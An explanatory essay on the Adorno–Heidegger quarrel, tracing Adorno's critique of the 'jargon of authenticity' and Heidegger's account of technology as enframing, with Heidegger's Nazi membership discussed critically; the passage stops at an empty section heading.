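# Adorno versus Heidegger: The Jargon of Authenticity and two philosophies of technology

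## Who were Adorno and Heidegger, and why was there no debate between them?

Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) and Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) were two of the most influential German philosophers of the twentieth century. In 1964 Adorno published *The Jargon of Authenticity*, a polemic against the language of Heidegger and of the German existentialists who drew on him. Ten years earlier Heidegger had published "The Question Concerning Technology", an essay about a world in which everything counts as material for use. Adorno shared much of Heidegger's alarm at such a world but explained it differently. The two men never debated each other.

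### Heidegger and *Being and Time*

Heidegger grew up in Messkirch, a small town in southwest Germany, where his father was a cooper and the sexton of the Catholic church. He studied theology, natural science and mathematics before he settled on philosophy. In 1919 he became assistant to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which studies things as they appear in experience. *Being and Time* (1927) made Heidegger famous, although he published only about a third of the planned work. A year later he took over Husserl's chair at Freiburg.

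The book asks what it means for something to be. Heidegger called this the question of Being, and he distinguished Being from particular things, such as hammers, rivers and numbers, which the various sciences and crafts deal with. Ontology is the inquiry into Being. Heidegger thought that it had to come before the special sciences and start from human beings, who already have some understanding of what it is to be. He called human beings, in so far as they have this understanding, Dasein, an ordinary German word for "existence". Unlike a stone, a person has a stake in what they are, because who they are stays partly open for as long as they live.

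A man writing to a friend whose mother has died hardly notices his pen while the writing goes well. For Heidegger, the pen's being as a tool consists in its use for writing and its connection with the paper, desk and chair. It becomes an object with a certain length and weight only when it runs dry. The man exists in a different way, because he is a friend and can live up to being one or fail at it. He then writes what one writes on such occasions: "deepest sympathy", "our thoughts are with you". Nobody in particular laid down these phrases, but he follows them. Heidegger called this anonymous authority *das Man*, from the German pronoun for "one", and English translators usually call it "the they". It relieves people of having to choose by settling in advance what a fitting response would be.

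The alternative is authenticity. The German word, *Eigentlichkeit*, contains *eigen*, "own", and the authentic person owns what he does, in the sense of taking responsibility for it. The man with the pen need not be original. He might think about his friend, decide what he wants to stand by, and still write the words everybody uses. He also does not have to uncover a true self buried by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* expressly rejects that reading. Commentators disagree about what else owning one's existence involves. Hubert Dreyfus took it to be a practised skill in judging what each situation calls for, while William Blattner takes it to be loyalty to who one now finds oneself to be.

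Heidegger also insisted that he was not preaching. He wrote that life under the "they" was a structure of human existence, not a "bad and deplorable" property of it. Readers have often found this hard to believe, since his vocabulary ("falling", "idle talk", "being lost") sounds like reproach.

### Adorno and the Frankfurt School

Adorno came from a wealthy and musical household in Frankfurt. His father was a wine merchant from an assimilated Jewish background, and his mother was a Catholic and an accomplished singer. He studied philosophy in Frankfurt and composition in Vienna with Alban Berg, and he wrote on music all his life. He was most closely associated with the Institute for Social Research, founded in Frankfurt in 1923 as an independent centre for Marxist scholarship. Max Horkheimer directed it from 1930, and its members included Herbert Marcuse and Erich Fromm. The group later became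 known as the Frankfurt School, and its approach as critical theory.

These thinkers took from Marx the idea that capitalism shapes how people see the world as well as how they earn a living. An hourly wage in a warehouse illustrates three of their terms. People say that an hour of packing is worth so many euros, much as they say that a box weighs ten kilos. But the wage depends on who owns the warehouse, who needs the work, how strong the union is and what the law allows. Critical theorists use the term reification when relations between people come to look like a fixed property of a thing. The belief that the market sets wages naturally, and that nobody could arrange them differently, is ideology, an idea that helps to preserve a social arrangement by making it look natural. A manager working out how to get more parcels packed per hour may reason very well, but the calculation leaves out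 whether the parcels are worth sending and whether anyone should spend a life packing them. Instrumental reason is reason reduced to the search for efficient means.

Adorno used the term "second nature" early on for what history has made but people mistake for nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, he developed the idea in a 1932 paper and returned to it in his late work. The idea also separates him from Heidegger, who wanted to describe structures that belong to human existence as such. Adorno wanted to know which society had produced any such supposed structure.

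### From the first attack to *Negative Dialectics*

Adorno opened the quarrel in 1931, aged 27, with his inaugural lecture at the University of Frankfurt, "The Actuality of Philosophy". He argued that anyone who takes up philosophy now must give up the old illusion that thought can grasp the whole of reality. Fernández Barcina (2021), in *El tiempo de la historia*, reconstructs the resulting objection to Heidegger. *Being and Time* begins from the claim that whoever asks about Being already stands in some relation to it. To Adorno, this assumed that philosophy's questions and reality still fit each other, which had become doubtful. Despite its novelty, Heidegger's ontology would then be a return to the old confidence of idealism, the tradition that puts mind or reason first.

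In the same lecture Adorno repeated a story about an influential academic philosopher he did not name. The philosopher had supposedly compared himself to an architect who designs a house, and the sociologist to a cat burglar who climbs up the outside and carries off whatever he can reach. Rodríguez Suárez (2023), in *Como un "gato ladrón"*, reports that people at the time attributed the remark to Heidegger, and she thinks the context supports this. Adorno accepted the role of burglar, replying that the house of philosophy was about to collapse and that a burglar who got a few half-forgotten things out of it would be doing a good deed.

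Adorno gave a second lecture, "The Idea of Natural History", in 1932. Heidegger had treated historicality, the fact of living within a history and drawing on it, as a lasting structure of Dasein. Adorno objected that this made history itself unchanging. In a short text from the same years, unpublished in his lifetime and written some thirty years before *The Jargon*, he complained that Heidegger's newly coined words separated language from the history it contains.

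Politics then separated the two men. In April 1933, shortly after Hitler came to power, Freiburg elected Heidegger rector of the university, and on 1 May he joined the Nazi Party. As rector he was responsible for bringing the university into line with the party's aims. He resigned in April 1934 but remained a party member until the regime fell in 1945. Scholars have since documented his antisemitism, and they still dispute what it and his party membership mean for his philosophy. The same regime expelled Adorno from his university post, along with other teachers who were of Jewish descent or held left-wing views. He left Germany in the spring of 1934 and lived in Oxford, New York and southern California, where he and Horkheimer wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a critical history of Western reason.

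Adorno and Heidegger both returned to German public life in 1949. Adorno came back to Frankfurt to teach philosophy and sociology. The French military government lifted the teaching ban it had imposed on Heidegger after the war, and on 1 December he began a series of four lectures in Bremen. The second, "Das Ge-Stell" (usually translated as "Enframing"), took its title from his term for the essence of modern technology and contained the first version of his thinking on the subject. He gave a much revised version in Munich on 18 November 1953 as "The Question Concerning Technology" and published it in 1954 in a volume of lectures and essays.

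Adorno had mixed feelings about Heidegger in these years. In 1949 he urged Horkheimer to review Heidegger's *Holzwege*, a collection of essays named after woodland tracks that lead nowhere, adding that Heidegger's liking for false trails was not very different from their own. A decade later he was preparing a full-scale attack. In June 1959 he wrote to Robert Minder, a professor of German literature in Paris, that it was time to take a look at *Heideggerei*, roughly "Heideggering". He proposed the title "Ontology and Dialectics" because he did not want to honour Heidegger by making him the subject. He used that title for a lecture course in Frankfurt in 1960–61 and for three lectures at the Collège de France in March 1961.

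Adorno published *The Jargon of Authenticity* in 1964 and *Negative Dialectics*, his main philosophical work, in 1966. The first part of *Negative Dialectics* is devoted to Heidegger's ontology. Rodríguez Suárez ranks both the course and *Negative Dialectics* well above *The Jargon* as philosophy. Students, however, could recognise their own surroundings in the polemic. *The Jargon* was the only book by Adorno that Detlev Claussen had read when he moved to Frankfurt in 1966 to study with him. In the interview *Critical theory and lived experience*, Claussen recalls finding in it everything he had suffered from intellectually as a student, which he sums up as "trivialised Heideggerianism".

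### A quarrel with one speaker

Adorno wrote about Heidegger for more than three decades. His editor, Rolf Tiedemann, found that Adorno discussed Heidegger more often than any other contemporary except Walter Benjamin, and counted as many as 600 citations in the collected writings. Deines (2010) points out in *Adorno and Heidegger* that Heidegger's many works never mention Adorno.

Hermann Mörchen gave the lack of debate between Adorno and Heidegger its usual name, a philosophical "refusal to communicate", in the subtitle of his long study *Adorno und Heidegger* (1981). While collecting material for it, he asked Heidegger whether the two had ever met. Heidegger remembered being introduced to Adorno in Frankfurt in January 1929, after giving a lecture there, but said this had not led to a longer conversation. He also said that Mörchen had once tried to persuade him to read Adorno, but that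 he never had.

Mörchen looked for motives on both sides, including rivalry, the wish to set oneself apart, and Adorno's general distrust of "communication". Deines applies the word "refusal" only to Heidegger, and the record supports him. Adorno may have been unfair to Heidegger, but he kept returning to his work for thirty years.

Heidegger's silence is harder to explain because he left no reasoned explanation for it. According to Rodríguez Suárez, he seems to have thought of Adorno as a sociologist, and if the story about the architect and the burglar is genuine, that would have been reason enough to ignore him. Contempt, which Fernández Barcina describes as mutual, also played a part. As a former Nazi rector, Heidegger may also have had little to gain from a public argument with a returned exile of Jewish descent. That motive is a guess, and it could not explain why he passed over Adorno's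 objections before 1933, when Adorno was a beginner and had not published his 1932 lecture.

Their different methods would have made a conversation difficult in any case. Deines says both men attacked the division of the world into subjects and objects, distrusted a purely instrumental and scientific reason, gave art a central place in culture, and felt that they needed new forms of expression for their thought. But Adorno analysed the tensions of a particular society at a particular time, whereas Heidegger looked beyond such circumstances to Being itself. Neither regarded his philosophy as one viewpoint among several. Adorno told his students in 1960 not to choose between ontology and dialectics as if they were buying a car or voting for a party. Shortly after Adorno's death, Horkheimer doubted that a productive dialogue between the two schools was possible.

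Heidegger's silence weakened Adorno's side of the argument. Rodríguez Suárez notes that in the lectures of 1960–61, Adorno sometimes misstates Heidegger's positions and misquotes his texts. Adorno's editor pointed out several such cases decades later. Had Heidegger replied, he would have pointed them out at once, and might have forced Adorno to sharpen the objections that still hold after the errors are corrected.

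It also left technology almost undiscussed between them. *The Jargon of Authenticity* is about language and ideology, specifically how certain solemn words work in a society and whom they serve. Mörchen sorted Adorno's quotations from Heidegger by source, using fifteen headings for the writings other than *Being and Time*. These include "Building Dwelling Thinking" but not "The Question Concerning Technology", which is in the same 1954 volume. The list cannot rule out a passing allusion, but it gives no sign that Adorno ever addressed the technology essay directly. The comparison between *The Jargon* and Heidegger's philosophy of technology is therefore largely the work of later readers, who have had to construct both sides of the exchange themselves.

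## What does The Jargon of Authenticity accuse Heidegger of, and is the charge fair?

*Jargon der Eigentlichkeit* (1964) opens with a story about Adorno's friend Siegfried Kracauer, a journalist who later wrote on film. In the early 1920s, a group of people working in philosophy, sociology and theology were planning a meeting. They belonged to the circle around the religious thinkers Eugen Rosenstock and Franz Rosenzweig, and sceptics called them "the Authentic Ones". Most of them had changed their religion, and Adorno says they cared more about having newly found one than about what it taught. Kracauer felt drawn to them, but they did not invite him and let him know that he was not authentic enough. He had hesitated over the leap into faith that they admired in the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. He suspected that a religion people choose by their own free reasoning stays subject to that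 reasoning, and so cannot be the absolute authority they want it to be.

On Adorno's account, the cult of authenticity already existed some years before *Being and Time* came out. Heidegger gave it a philosophy, and so won over people who wanted the solemnity of religion without having to join a church. The subtitle of *The Jargon of Authenticity*, "On German Ideology", recalls *The German Ideology*, in which Marx and Engels attacked the followers of Hegel in the 1840s for treating ideas as the real movers of history. Stoel (2018), in *Peter E. Gordon, Adorno and Existence*, a review of Gordon's 2016 book, explains that Adorno thought existentialism had brought back the idealism that Marx and Engels criticised for legitimating hidden relations of domination.

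Adorno's argument against Heidegger is spread over two books, *The Jargon of Authenticity* and *Negative Dialectics*. He wrote the *Jargon* between 1962 and 1964. Simonetti (2023), in *La jerga del perjuicio*, a defence of Heidegger, says that Adorno first meant it as a chapter of *Negative Dialectics*, and Adorno confirms in a note at the end of the *Jargon* that he planned it as part of that work. He says he took it out because it had grown too long and because its sociology and its close attention to the look and sound of words no longer suited the plan.

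### How a jargon word works

Adorno's examples include "mission", "call", "encounter", "genuine conversation", "statement", "concern" and "commitment". Most of these are everyday German words, and he refuses to draw up a list of forbidden words. A firm that has received an *Auftrag*, an order or commission, may say so. Beck (2021), in *Jargon, Bullshit, sinnlos*, contrasts this with an organisation that speaks of "our *Auftrag*" when nobody has commissioned anything.

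One of Adorno's examples is a centre for international discussions that called itself the House of Encounters. *Begegnung*, "encounter", ordinarily means that certain people met, and a listener can ask who they were and what they talked about. In the building's name, the word no longer refers to any particular meeting. It has instead what Adorno calls aura, a term he took from his friend Walter Benjamin, who used it for the air of unique presence around a work of art. The word's solemnity comes from religion, although the religious content has gone. This aura makes whatever happens in the building seem profound. Even a dull discussion there is supposed to rank above a discussion elsewhere, because living, existing human beings have "encountered" one another in it. Adorno remarks that such people could just as well discuss things, and that as long as they do not kill themselves they can hardly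 help existing.

Jargon leads listeners to agree before anyone has made a claim. For Adorno, a speaker uses jargon when he loads single words with significance at the expense of the sentence, the judgement and the thought. Adorno tells of a man who wrote, after a long separation, that he was "existentially secured". It took some reflection to work out that the man meant he had enough money.

Beck adds that the jargon serves a social function, hiding relations of power while assuring the speaker that he is more than an appendage of them. His present-day examples include a savings bank with the motto "What counts is people" and posters in doctors' surgeries reading "From human to human", which obscure the hierarchy between doctor and patient.

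Adorno accepted that philosophers also need words to carry more than their dictionary meaning. He argued that in philosophy the extra meaning builds up through a train of thought, as each word comes into relation with the others, whereas a speaker of the jargon treats it as a fixed property of the word. Critics soon accused Adorno of having a jargon of his own. Beck lists several, including the essayist Jean Améry and Heidegger's biographer Rüdiger Safranski, who both called it a "jargon of dialectics". Safranski identified a typical habit, pushing the reflexive pronoun *sich* towards the end of the clause. Some of Adorno's imitators would surely have failed his test, but that does not answer his criticism of the House of Encounters.

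### Heidegger and the people who sounded like him

Readers usually take the book as an attack on Heidegger, and Simonetti counts 178 mentions of his name in it. But Beck points out that the first part, which appeared as a separate essay in 1963, mentions him only in passing. In that part, Adorno writes about Protestant academies, adult education, youth groups and the speeches of officials and businessmen.

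Adorno also names philosophers other than Heidegger. Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher of religion, located truth in the relation between an "I" and a "Thou". Adorno objects that Buber separated Kierkegaard's idea of existence from the Christian doctrine it belonged to and turned it into a mere attitude. On Buber's view, anyone who asks whether a statement is true, and not just sincere, seems to be treating people as things. Adorno quotes Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who became a leading existential philosopher, grouping race theory, Marxism and psychoanalysis together as forces that destroy what people value. Otto Friedrich Bollnow, a philosopher of education, wrote *Neue Geborgenheit* ("New Shelteredness"), whose title refers to the feeling of being safe and looked after. Adorno quotes its description of a country Saturday evening, with the workshop tidied, the street swept, the children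 bathed and a deeply happy mood of rest settling on everyone. To Adorno, Bollnow was presenting a way of life that had mostly ceased to exist as though some absolute guaranteed it.

Adorno claims that the language of Buber and Jaspers prepared people to submit to authority, whatever it was used to say and even when the speakers believed they were resisting. He cannot be charging the two men with fascist opinions, since neither was a Nazi. Persecution drove Buber out of Germany, and Jaspers, whose wife was Jewish, lost his professorship. Adorno supports this large claim about their language with quotations and a very good ear, but he offers no evidence that people who talked about encounters became more obedient.

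The book is most convincing as a study of what happens to a philosophy when preachers, teachers and administrators take it up. For that purpose the crude version matters more than the subtle one, because the crude version was what people spoke. It is harder to say how far Heidegger was to blame for it. In *Being and Time* he had described "idle talk", in which people pass phrases along without having dealt with the matter themselves, so his defenders can say that he diagnosed his imitators in advance. Adorno also noticed the irony that the jargon depends on ambiguity, which Heidegger, its speakers' favourite philosopher, condemned.

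Adorno answers that Heidegger's own vocabulary works in a similar way. "Being" is one of the most general concepts there are, but Adorno says Heidegger uses it so heavily that readers forget it is a concept and take it for the most concrete thing of all. Epoché Magazine's *Revisiting Adorno's "Jargon of Authenticity" (1964)* connects Heidegger's taste for old-sounding words with his idea that modernity has buried truth and thinkers must dig it up again. On that view, a word seems closer to the truth simply because it is archaic.

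### From hardship to a structure of existence

Güneş (2024), in *Adorno and Heidegger: The Authenticity Debate*, sorts Adorno's objections into four groups. The first concerns language. The second is that the jargon justifies bourgeois values and makes individuals passive. The third, which supports the others, is that Heidegger presents experiences shaped by capitalism as features of existence. The fourth is that he glorifies death.

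A lecture Heidegger gave in Darmstadt in 1951, when West Germany was short of millions of homes, shows what Adorno had in mind. Heidegger acknowledged the shortage, but said that the real plight of dwelling was older than the world wars and their destruction, and that people must first learn to dwell. Adorno took the matter up from a book by Bollnow, who approved of Heidegger's thoughts on it. Someone can certainly have a flat and still feel lost in the world, but if the real homelessness is older than any war, no building programme can do much about it.

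People in a modern economy are often powerless, insecure and afraid of dying, and Adorno argues that much of this comes from the way their society works. Heidegger, he says, treats these conditions as part of Dasein, or human existence, itself. That would mean they cannot change, and people can decide only what attitude to take to them. Bearing them resolutely then counts as a distinction, and the conditions themselves begin to look dignified. For instance, Heidegger says that Dasein is "thrown", meaning that nobody chooses the life they start from. Adorno sees in this the blind social fate that puts people in different positions.

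The obvious reply is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. People died, and depended on others, long before there were factories. Heidegger could say that he describes the general condition and leaves its changing forms to historians and sociologists. This defence depends on his descriptions being general. *Being and Time* introduces the "they" with the examples of public transport and newspapers, which a medieval villager did not have. The village may have had its own version of the "they", but Heidegger would need to show this, and his examples suggest that he generalised from the modern city.

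Güneş finds an answer in Heidegger's claim that Dasein is always being-in-the-world. On this view, the tools, customs and other people around a person are part of who they are from the start, not things that a separate inner self encounters later. Owning one's existence would then include understanding one's social and political situation, and might lead one to criticise it. *Authenticity and Critique* similarly argues that Heidegger's account of the "they" and of inauthenticity could contribute to the critique of alienation and reification. Herbert Marcuse, a major critic of capitalism and Adorno's colleague at the Institute, had studied with Heidegger in the late 1920s and drew on his ideas into the 1960s.

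This reply answers the charge that Heidegger's philosophy must make people passive, but it does not show that authenticity favours criticism over obedience. The concept allows a resolute person to grasp the situation and join a strike, but it also allows them to join the Nazi Party, as Heidegger did in 1933 when he thought he was grasping the situation.

### Owning oneself, facing death and living on the land

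Adorno attacks this emptiness in the idea of owning oneself. He argues that an individual who can no longer rely on any secure possession clings to his own self as the last thing nobody can take away. This is poor consolation, since it means only that one is still what one is. Adorno adds that because authenticity names no particular quality, even a torturer could claim it, provided he was truly a torturer. Simonetti replies that Heidegger never meant the word as moral praise and that opposite kinds of people can be authentic. This is a defensible reading of *Being and Time*, but it grants Adorno's point, because a term that fits the torturer as well as his victim cannot serve as the moral praise it was meant to be in sermons and speeches.

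Heidegger's account of death is meant to fill out the bare idea of selfhood. Other people can stand in for me at work or at a meeting, but nobody can die my death for me. He thought that a person who faces this breaks free of the "they" and sees life as their own. Adorno answers that only a philosophy that recognised no one but the self could rank my death above everyone else's. He also thinks Heidegger valued death as the one exception to a world of exchange where everything, including a worker, is replaceable. War and the death camps had removed even that exception. In *Negative Dialectics* Adorno writes that people in the camps died as specimens and no longer as individuals.

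Simonetti objects that Heidegger only says that we die, and that keeping death in mind is supposed to make life fuller. This is fair to *Being and Time*, which recommends neither dying nor brooding over it. Adorno has stronger evidence in Heidegger's later praise of sacrifice. He quotes a Nazi official who wrote in 1938 that sacrifice would make Germans free, and compares this with a passage in Heidegger's "What Is Metaphysics?" that praises sacrifice as giving up human life to preserve the truth of Being. Heidegger added the passage in 1943, during the war, and the 1960 edition kept a slightly toned-down version. But Adorno overreaches when he suggests that growing control over living processes might one day abolish death. His argument that many deaths have social causes doesn't depend on that possibility.

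Adorno's attack on Heidegger's view of rural life starts from what Heidegger said about himself. In a 1934 radio talk explaining why he had refused a professorship in Berlin, Heidegger said that his work belonged to the Black Forest and its people, and described sitting in silence with the farmers in the evenings. Adorno objects that small farmers survived only on handouts from the market society they seemed to stand outside, and by exploiting their own families. He argues that people whose work ties them to one place make a virtue of it, and that Heidegger then presents this virtue as something originally human.

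Simonetti is right that Adorno shows little interest in whether farmers liked their lives, and that a grower who resents the wholesaler's margin may have a good reason. But he also argues that farmers cannot go bankrupt because they are self-sufficient, which was not true of West German smallholders in the 1960s, whose farms were closing by the thousand. Worse, he repeatedly explains Adorno's views by a "Jewish spirit" that has no native soil and no peasants. That answers none of Adorno's arguments, and it revives the antisemitic cliché of the rootless Jew. Adorno had identified this cliché in The Jargon of Authenticity, where he says that Heidegger's philosophy of 1927 pins the yellow badge on the rootless intellectual.

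### The argument about "is"

*A Critique for Fundamental Ontology* describes Adorno's method in the two books as immanent critique, which takes up a philosophy on its own terms and follows it to the point where it fails. The most technical part of this critique, in *Negative Dialectics*, concerns a single word.

Adorno argues that Heidegger takes what is common to every use of the word "is" and treats it as the name of something prior to both subject and predicate, which Heidegger calls Being. In the sentence "The stove is hot", the word "is" joins a subject to a predicate. A grammarian can discuss the word in general, but it has a definite meaning only when a sentence uses it to describe something in particular, such as a stove. If Adorno is right, Heidegger makes the mistake he accused the philosophical tradition of making, because he treats what is not a thing as a thing.

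Heidegger had a reply, since he had always distinguished Being from particular things and did not start from sentences. Someone writing with a pen understands it as a pen before judging that it is black, and *Being and Time* derives the "is" of the judgement from that practical understanding. Adorno's grammatical argument does not by itself address this understanding. He would have to add that using a pen also depends on concepts and on a history of writing, which is plausible but a different argument. Adorno is more convincing against Heidegger's later writings, where Being "sends" and "grants" things to human beings, because denying that Being is a thing is no longer a sufficient answer once it is the subject of such verbs.

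### Did Adorno misread him?

Adorno conceded that Heidegger "reaches the very borders" of the insight that there is non-identity in identity. Non-identity is Adorno's term for what a concept leaves out of the thing it describes. A stove, for example, is always more than the word "stove" captures. In Adorno's view, Heidegger saw that "Being" could be neither a plain fact nor a mere concept, but hid the contradiction instead of working through it.

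Gordon builds his interpretation on this remark. He argues that Adorno arrived at his own philosophy through critical readings of Kierkegaard, Husserl and Heidegger. All three wanted to get past abstract concepts to the things themselves. As Stoel summarises it, Adorno thought they reached only a "pseudo-concreteness", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Günther Anders, because what they found was still shaped by the categories they had brought with them. Adorno shared their aim and meant his own philosophy to achieve it.

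Westerman, in *Peter Gordon. Adorno and Existence*, another review of the book, accepts this account of Adorno's development but doubts that he read other philosophers accurately. Westerman considers Adorno's portraits of Kierkegaard and Husserl almost worthless as accounts of those thinkers. He argues that Adorno found bourgeois society in their books because he already had the idea when he read them, and so left out whatever did not fit, which is the fault he found in concepts. Gordon deliberately leaves the question of accuracy aside. Westerman extends the verdict to Heidegger only "to a degree", and his detailed evidence concerns the other two. Adorno ignored Kierkegaard's use of pseudonyms, and he admitted that Husserl was merely the occasion for his book. The case against Adorno's reading of Heidegger therefore has to rest on particular passages, such as the ones on death and on "is".

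The philosopher Iain Macdonald challenges the core of that reading in a 2008 chapter on conscience and non-identity. As Deines reports it, Macdonald argues that Heidegger's account of authenticity sets out what makes it possible to think the non-identical at all, and that in this respect Heidegger is closer to Hegel's dialectic than Adorno is. In *Being and Time*, conscience calls a person away from what "one" does, without giving instructions, and reminds them that no role they occupy, such as being a clerk, exhausts who they could be. The authentic self would then never fully coincide with itself, which would make it quite unlike the secure last possession that Adorno mocked.

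This is the best reply to the charge about self-ownership, and it brings Heidegger surprisingly close to Adorno. They still differ over why the clerk is more than a clerk. Heidegger thinks this would be true of anyone in any society, while Adorno asks who gains from keeping the clerk at the desk and what he might have become if the work had been organised differently.

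## What does Heidegger say technology is?

Heidegger says at the start of *The Question Concerning Technology* that he wants to prepare a "free relationship" to technology. In his view, people who reject technology are as tied to it as people who celebrate it, and those who think it neutral are worst off. Much of his argument depends on a long discussion of Greek words, which comes before his example of a forester who serves the paper industry, whether he knows it or not.

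Most people think technology is neutral. The usual definition is that technology is a means to an end, and that making and using such means is a human activity. Heidegger accepts that this definition is correct, and that it fits a radar station as well as a weather vane. But anyone who stops there will treat every problem with technology as a need for better control, and he observes that the wish to master machines grows more urgent as they threaten to slip out of control. For Heidegger, a correct statement can describe something about a thing without reaching its essence. He says the essence of technology is nothing technological, just as what makes every tree a tree is not itself a tree.

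### From a silver chalice to revealing

To find the essence, Heidegger asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and philosophers since Aristotle have counted four causes. His example is a silver chalice. Silver is its matter, the shape of a chalice is its form, the religious rite is its end, and the silversmith makes it. Heidegger says the Greek word for cause, *aition*, meant that to which something else is indebted, so the chalice owes its existence to the silver, the shape, the rite and the smith together. Modern readers tend to regard the smith as the real cause, because they think of a cause as whatever produces an effect. In Heidegger's account, the smith considers the other three and gathers them so that a chalice can stand ready for use.

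Heidegger claims that Aristotle had no notion of a cause that produces effects. This is hard to reconcile with the *Physics*, where Aristotle lists the source of a change among the causes and gives as examples a child's father and the maker of a thing. But Heidegger's argument needs only the idea that when something is made, a thing that was not there comes to be there for people to see and use. He calls this bringing-forth (*poiesis* in Greek), and he counts the opening of a blossom as another case of it. In both cases something comes out of concealment. He calls the way things come to show themselves as what they are "revealing", and he connects it with *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth.

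The word "technology" comes from *techne*, which once named a kind of knowledge. A shipbuilder pictures the finished ship before he picks up a tool, and considers timber and shape in light of it. Heidegger concludes that technology is first of all a way of revealing.

### The river, the airliner and the forester

Heidegger argues that modern technology is also a way of revealing, despite the obvious objection that his account may suit Greek craftsmen but has nothing to do with turbines. Modern technology reveals in a different way, which he calls "challenging". It demands that nature supply energy that people can extract and store. An old windmill's sails turn when the wind blows, and the miller stores none of the wind's energy. Coal, by contrast, is stockpiled until somebody wants heat to make the steam that drives a factory's wheels.

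Heidegger's best-known example is the hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. He says that the old wooden bridge, which joined the banks for hundreds of years, was built into the river, whereas the river is dammed up into the plant. The power station makes the Rhine a supplier of water power. Heidegger grants that it may still be a river in a landscape, but only as a sight that the holiday industry provides for tour groups. He contrasts this river with the one in "The Rhine", a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin (1770–1843).

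Old and new technology differ less sharply than Heidegger suggests. Medieval millers also stored energy for use on demand, by damming streams to form ponds. Heidegger could reply that a millpond served one mill, whereas a power station feeds a network in which every part exists to supply another part. That difference is real, but it looks like one of degree, and his argument needs a difference in kind.

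In such a network, things become what Heidegger calls standing-reserve (*Bestand*), or stock kept ready for further use. An airliner on a runway looks like an object one could walk around and describe, but as standing-reserve it is there only to make transport possible, and every part of it must be ready for take-off.

Enframing, in German *Gestell*, is Heidegger's name for the way of revealing in which everything shows up as something to be ordered and used. The German word ordinarily means a rack or a frame. Heidegger connects it with the verb *stellen*, "to set" or "to place", and the prefix *Ge-*, which gathers things together, as mountains form a *Gebirge*, a mountain range. Enframing is neither a machine nor a general term for machines. He thinks it was already at work in seventeenth-century physics, when scientists began to treat nature as a system of forces they could calculate in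 advance. He holds that the essence of power-driven machinery therefore came long before the machinery itself. This is difficult to test because he also says that an essence stays hidden until late, so the date of an invention could not count against him.

Heidegger gives the example of a forester who measures felled timber and to all appearances walks the same path as his grandfather. But the timber will be made into cellulose, and the cellulose into paper for newspapers and magazines, which provide their readers with a set of opinions that is then available on demand. Heidegger says that profit-making in the lumber industry commands the forester, though he does not pursue the point. He also mentions the phrases "human resources" and "supply of patients for a clinic", in which people already figure as stock. He thinks people never become merely stock, because they also do the ordering.

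### The danger and what might save people from it

Heidegger fears that human beings will come to count as standing-reserve even while they imagine themselves lords of the earth and believe that everything they meet is their own product. He also fears that enframing will drive out every other way of revealing, including the bringing-forth of the craftsman and the poet, so that people no longer notice it is one way among others. A forester who could see only cubic metres of timber, for example, would not feel that he had lost anything. Heidegger considers these dangers greater than that of lethal machines.

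Heidegger then quotes two lines by Hölderlin, which say that where danger is, the saving power also grows. He tries to support this by arguing that enframing is a way of revealing, and that revealing needs human beings, to whom things can show themselves. Whoever understands this has rediscovered that role, and can see that things might show themselves differently. The conclusion is modest, and Heidegger grants that understanding a danger does not remove it. He says that people can foster the saving power only "here and now and in little things".

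Heidegger places some hope in art, because the Greeks used *techne* for both the fine arts and the crafts. Art is similar enough to technology to confront it, since an artist also makes something appear, but also different enough, since art belongs to bringing-forth. He says no one can tell whether art can still play this part.

In a 1955 speech in Messkirch, Heidegger gave more practical advice. He recommended releasement (*Gelassenheit*), which means using technical devices without letting them determine how we understand everything. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, illustrates it with the Amish, a Christian community in North America known for its caution about new devices. Some leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls do not interrupt time with family and neighbours. They may try a device for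 years before deciding whether it strengthens the community, and have accepted electric barbecues but not cars. Thomson draws from Heidegger the test that people should be able to let go of a device, but admits that pacemakers and hearing aids show the test needs refining.

People may also remain bound to a device after switching it off. In *Constellating Technology*, Babich recalls a thought experiment from Heidegger's 1949 Bremen lectures in which every radio on earth suddenly disappears. The listeners would be bored and at a loss, and so still bound to the radio. Babich concludes that nobody can have modern technology only in part, and that releasement is harder than it sounds.

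Thomson's *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025) extends Heidegger's diagnosis to generative AI. Thomson takes "artificial intelligence" to also mean a sham intelligence, a calculating rationality that cannot understand its own situation. He sees the hope that a superintelligent machine will rescue humanity as a symptom of the problem.

### Is enframing a fate?

Heidegger says that enframing is not merely a human doing. Late in life, in the *Four Seminars*, he went further and said it was in no way a product of human machination. It seems to follow that nobody can do anything about it. Marcuse accused him of a "hopeless heteronomism", meaning that Heidegger had lost faith in people's ability to choose their own ends by reason. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who studied with Marcuse, calls Heidegger a technological fetishist, someone who treats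 a human product as a power with purposes of its own.

Heidegger had tried to prevent this reading. He calls enframing a destining (*Geschick*, from *schicken*, "to send"), meaning that people find themselves already started on a certain way of revealing. But he insists that it is "never a fate that compels" and that people can listen to what claims them without simply obeying it. He sees the same compulsion in pushing blindly on with technology and in cursing it as the devil's work.

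Thomson builds the defence on this distinction. Feenberg assumes that an essence is permanent, but Heidegger used the word as a verb, for the way things make sense to people in a certain period. Periods end, and Heidegger hoped for a new beginning in which people would no longer treat everything as a resource. Thomson adds that Heidegger could see even a motorway interchange as putting people in touch with the meanings of their world, so he was not simply opposed to machines.

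This answers the charge that enframing must last for ever. But Marcuse's complaint was about self-determination, and Heidegger still holds that people cannot decide to end enframing. Thomson quotes Heidegger's statement that no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders can "brake or direct" the history of the atomic age. In *Die Kehre* ("The Turning"), the last of the Bremen lectures, Heidegger says that human beings can never overcome technology by themselves. Thomson denies that this excuses inaction, and argues in the 2025 book that the rush to fix each problem keeps people from seeing what the problems have in common. But Thomson also concedes there that Heidegger says too little about problems that need to be treated now. The earlier article calls Heidegger's view of democracy "excessively dim". Workers deciding whether to resist a new machine would learn from Heidegger how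 to think about it, but would get little guidance on what to do.

### The gas chambers and the Black Notebooks

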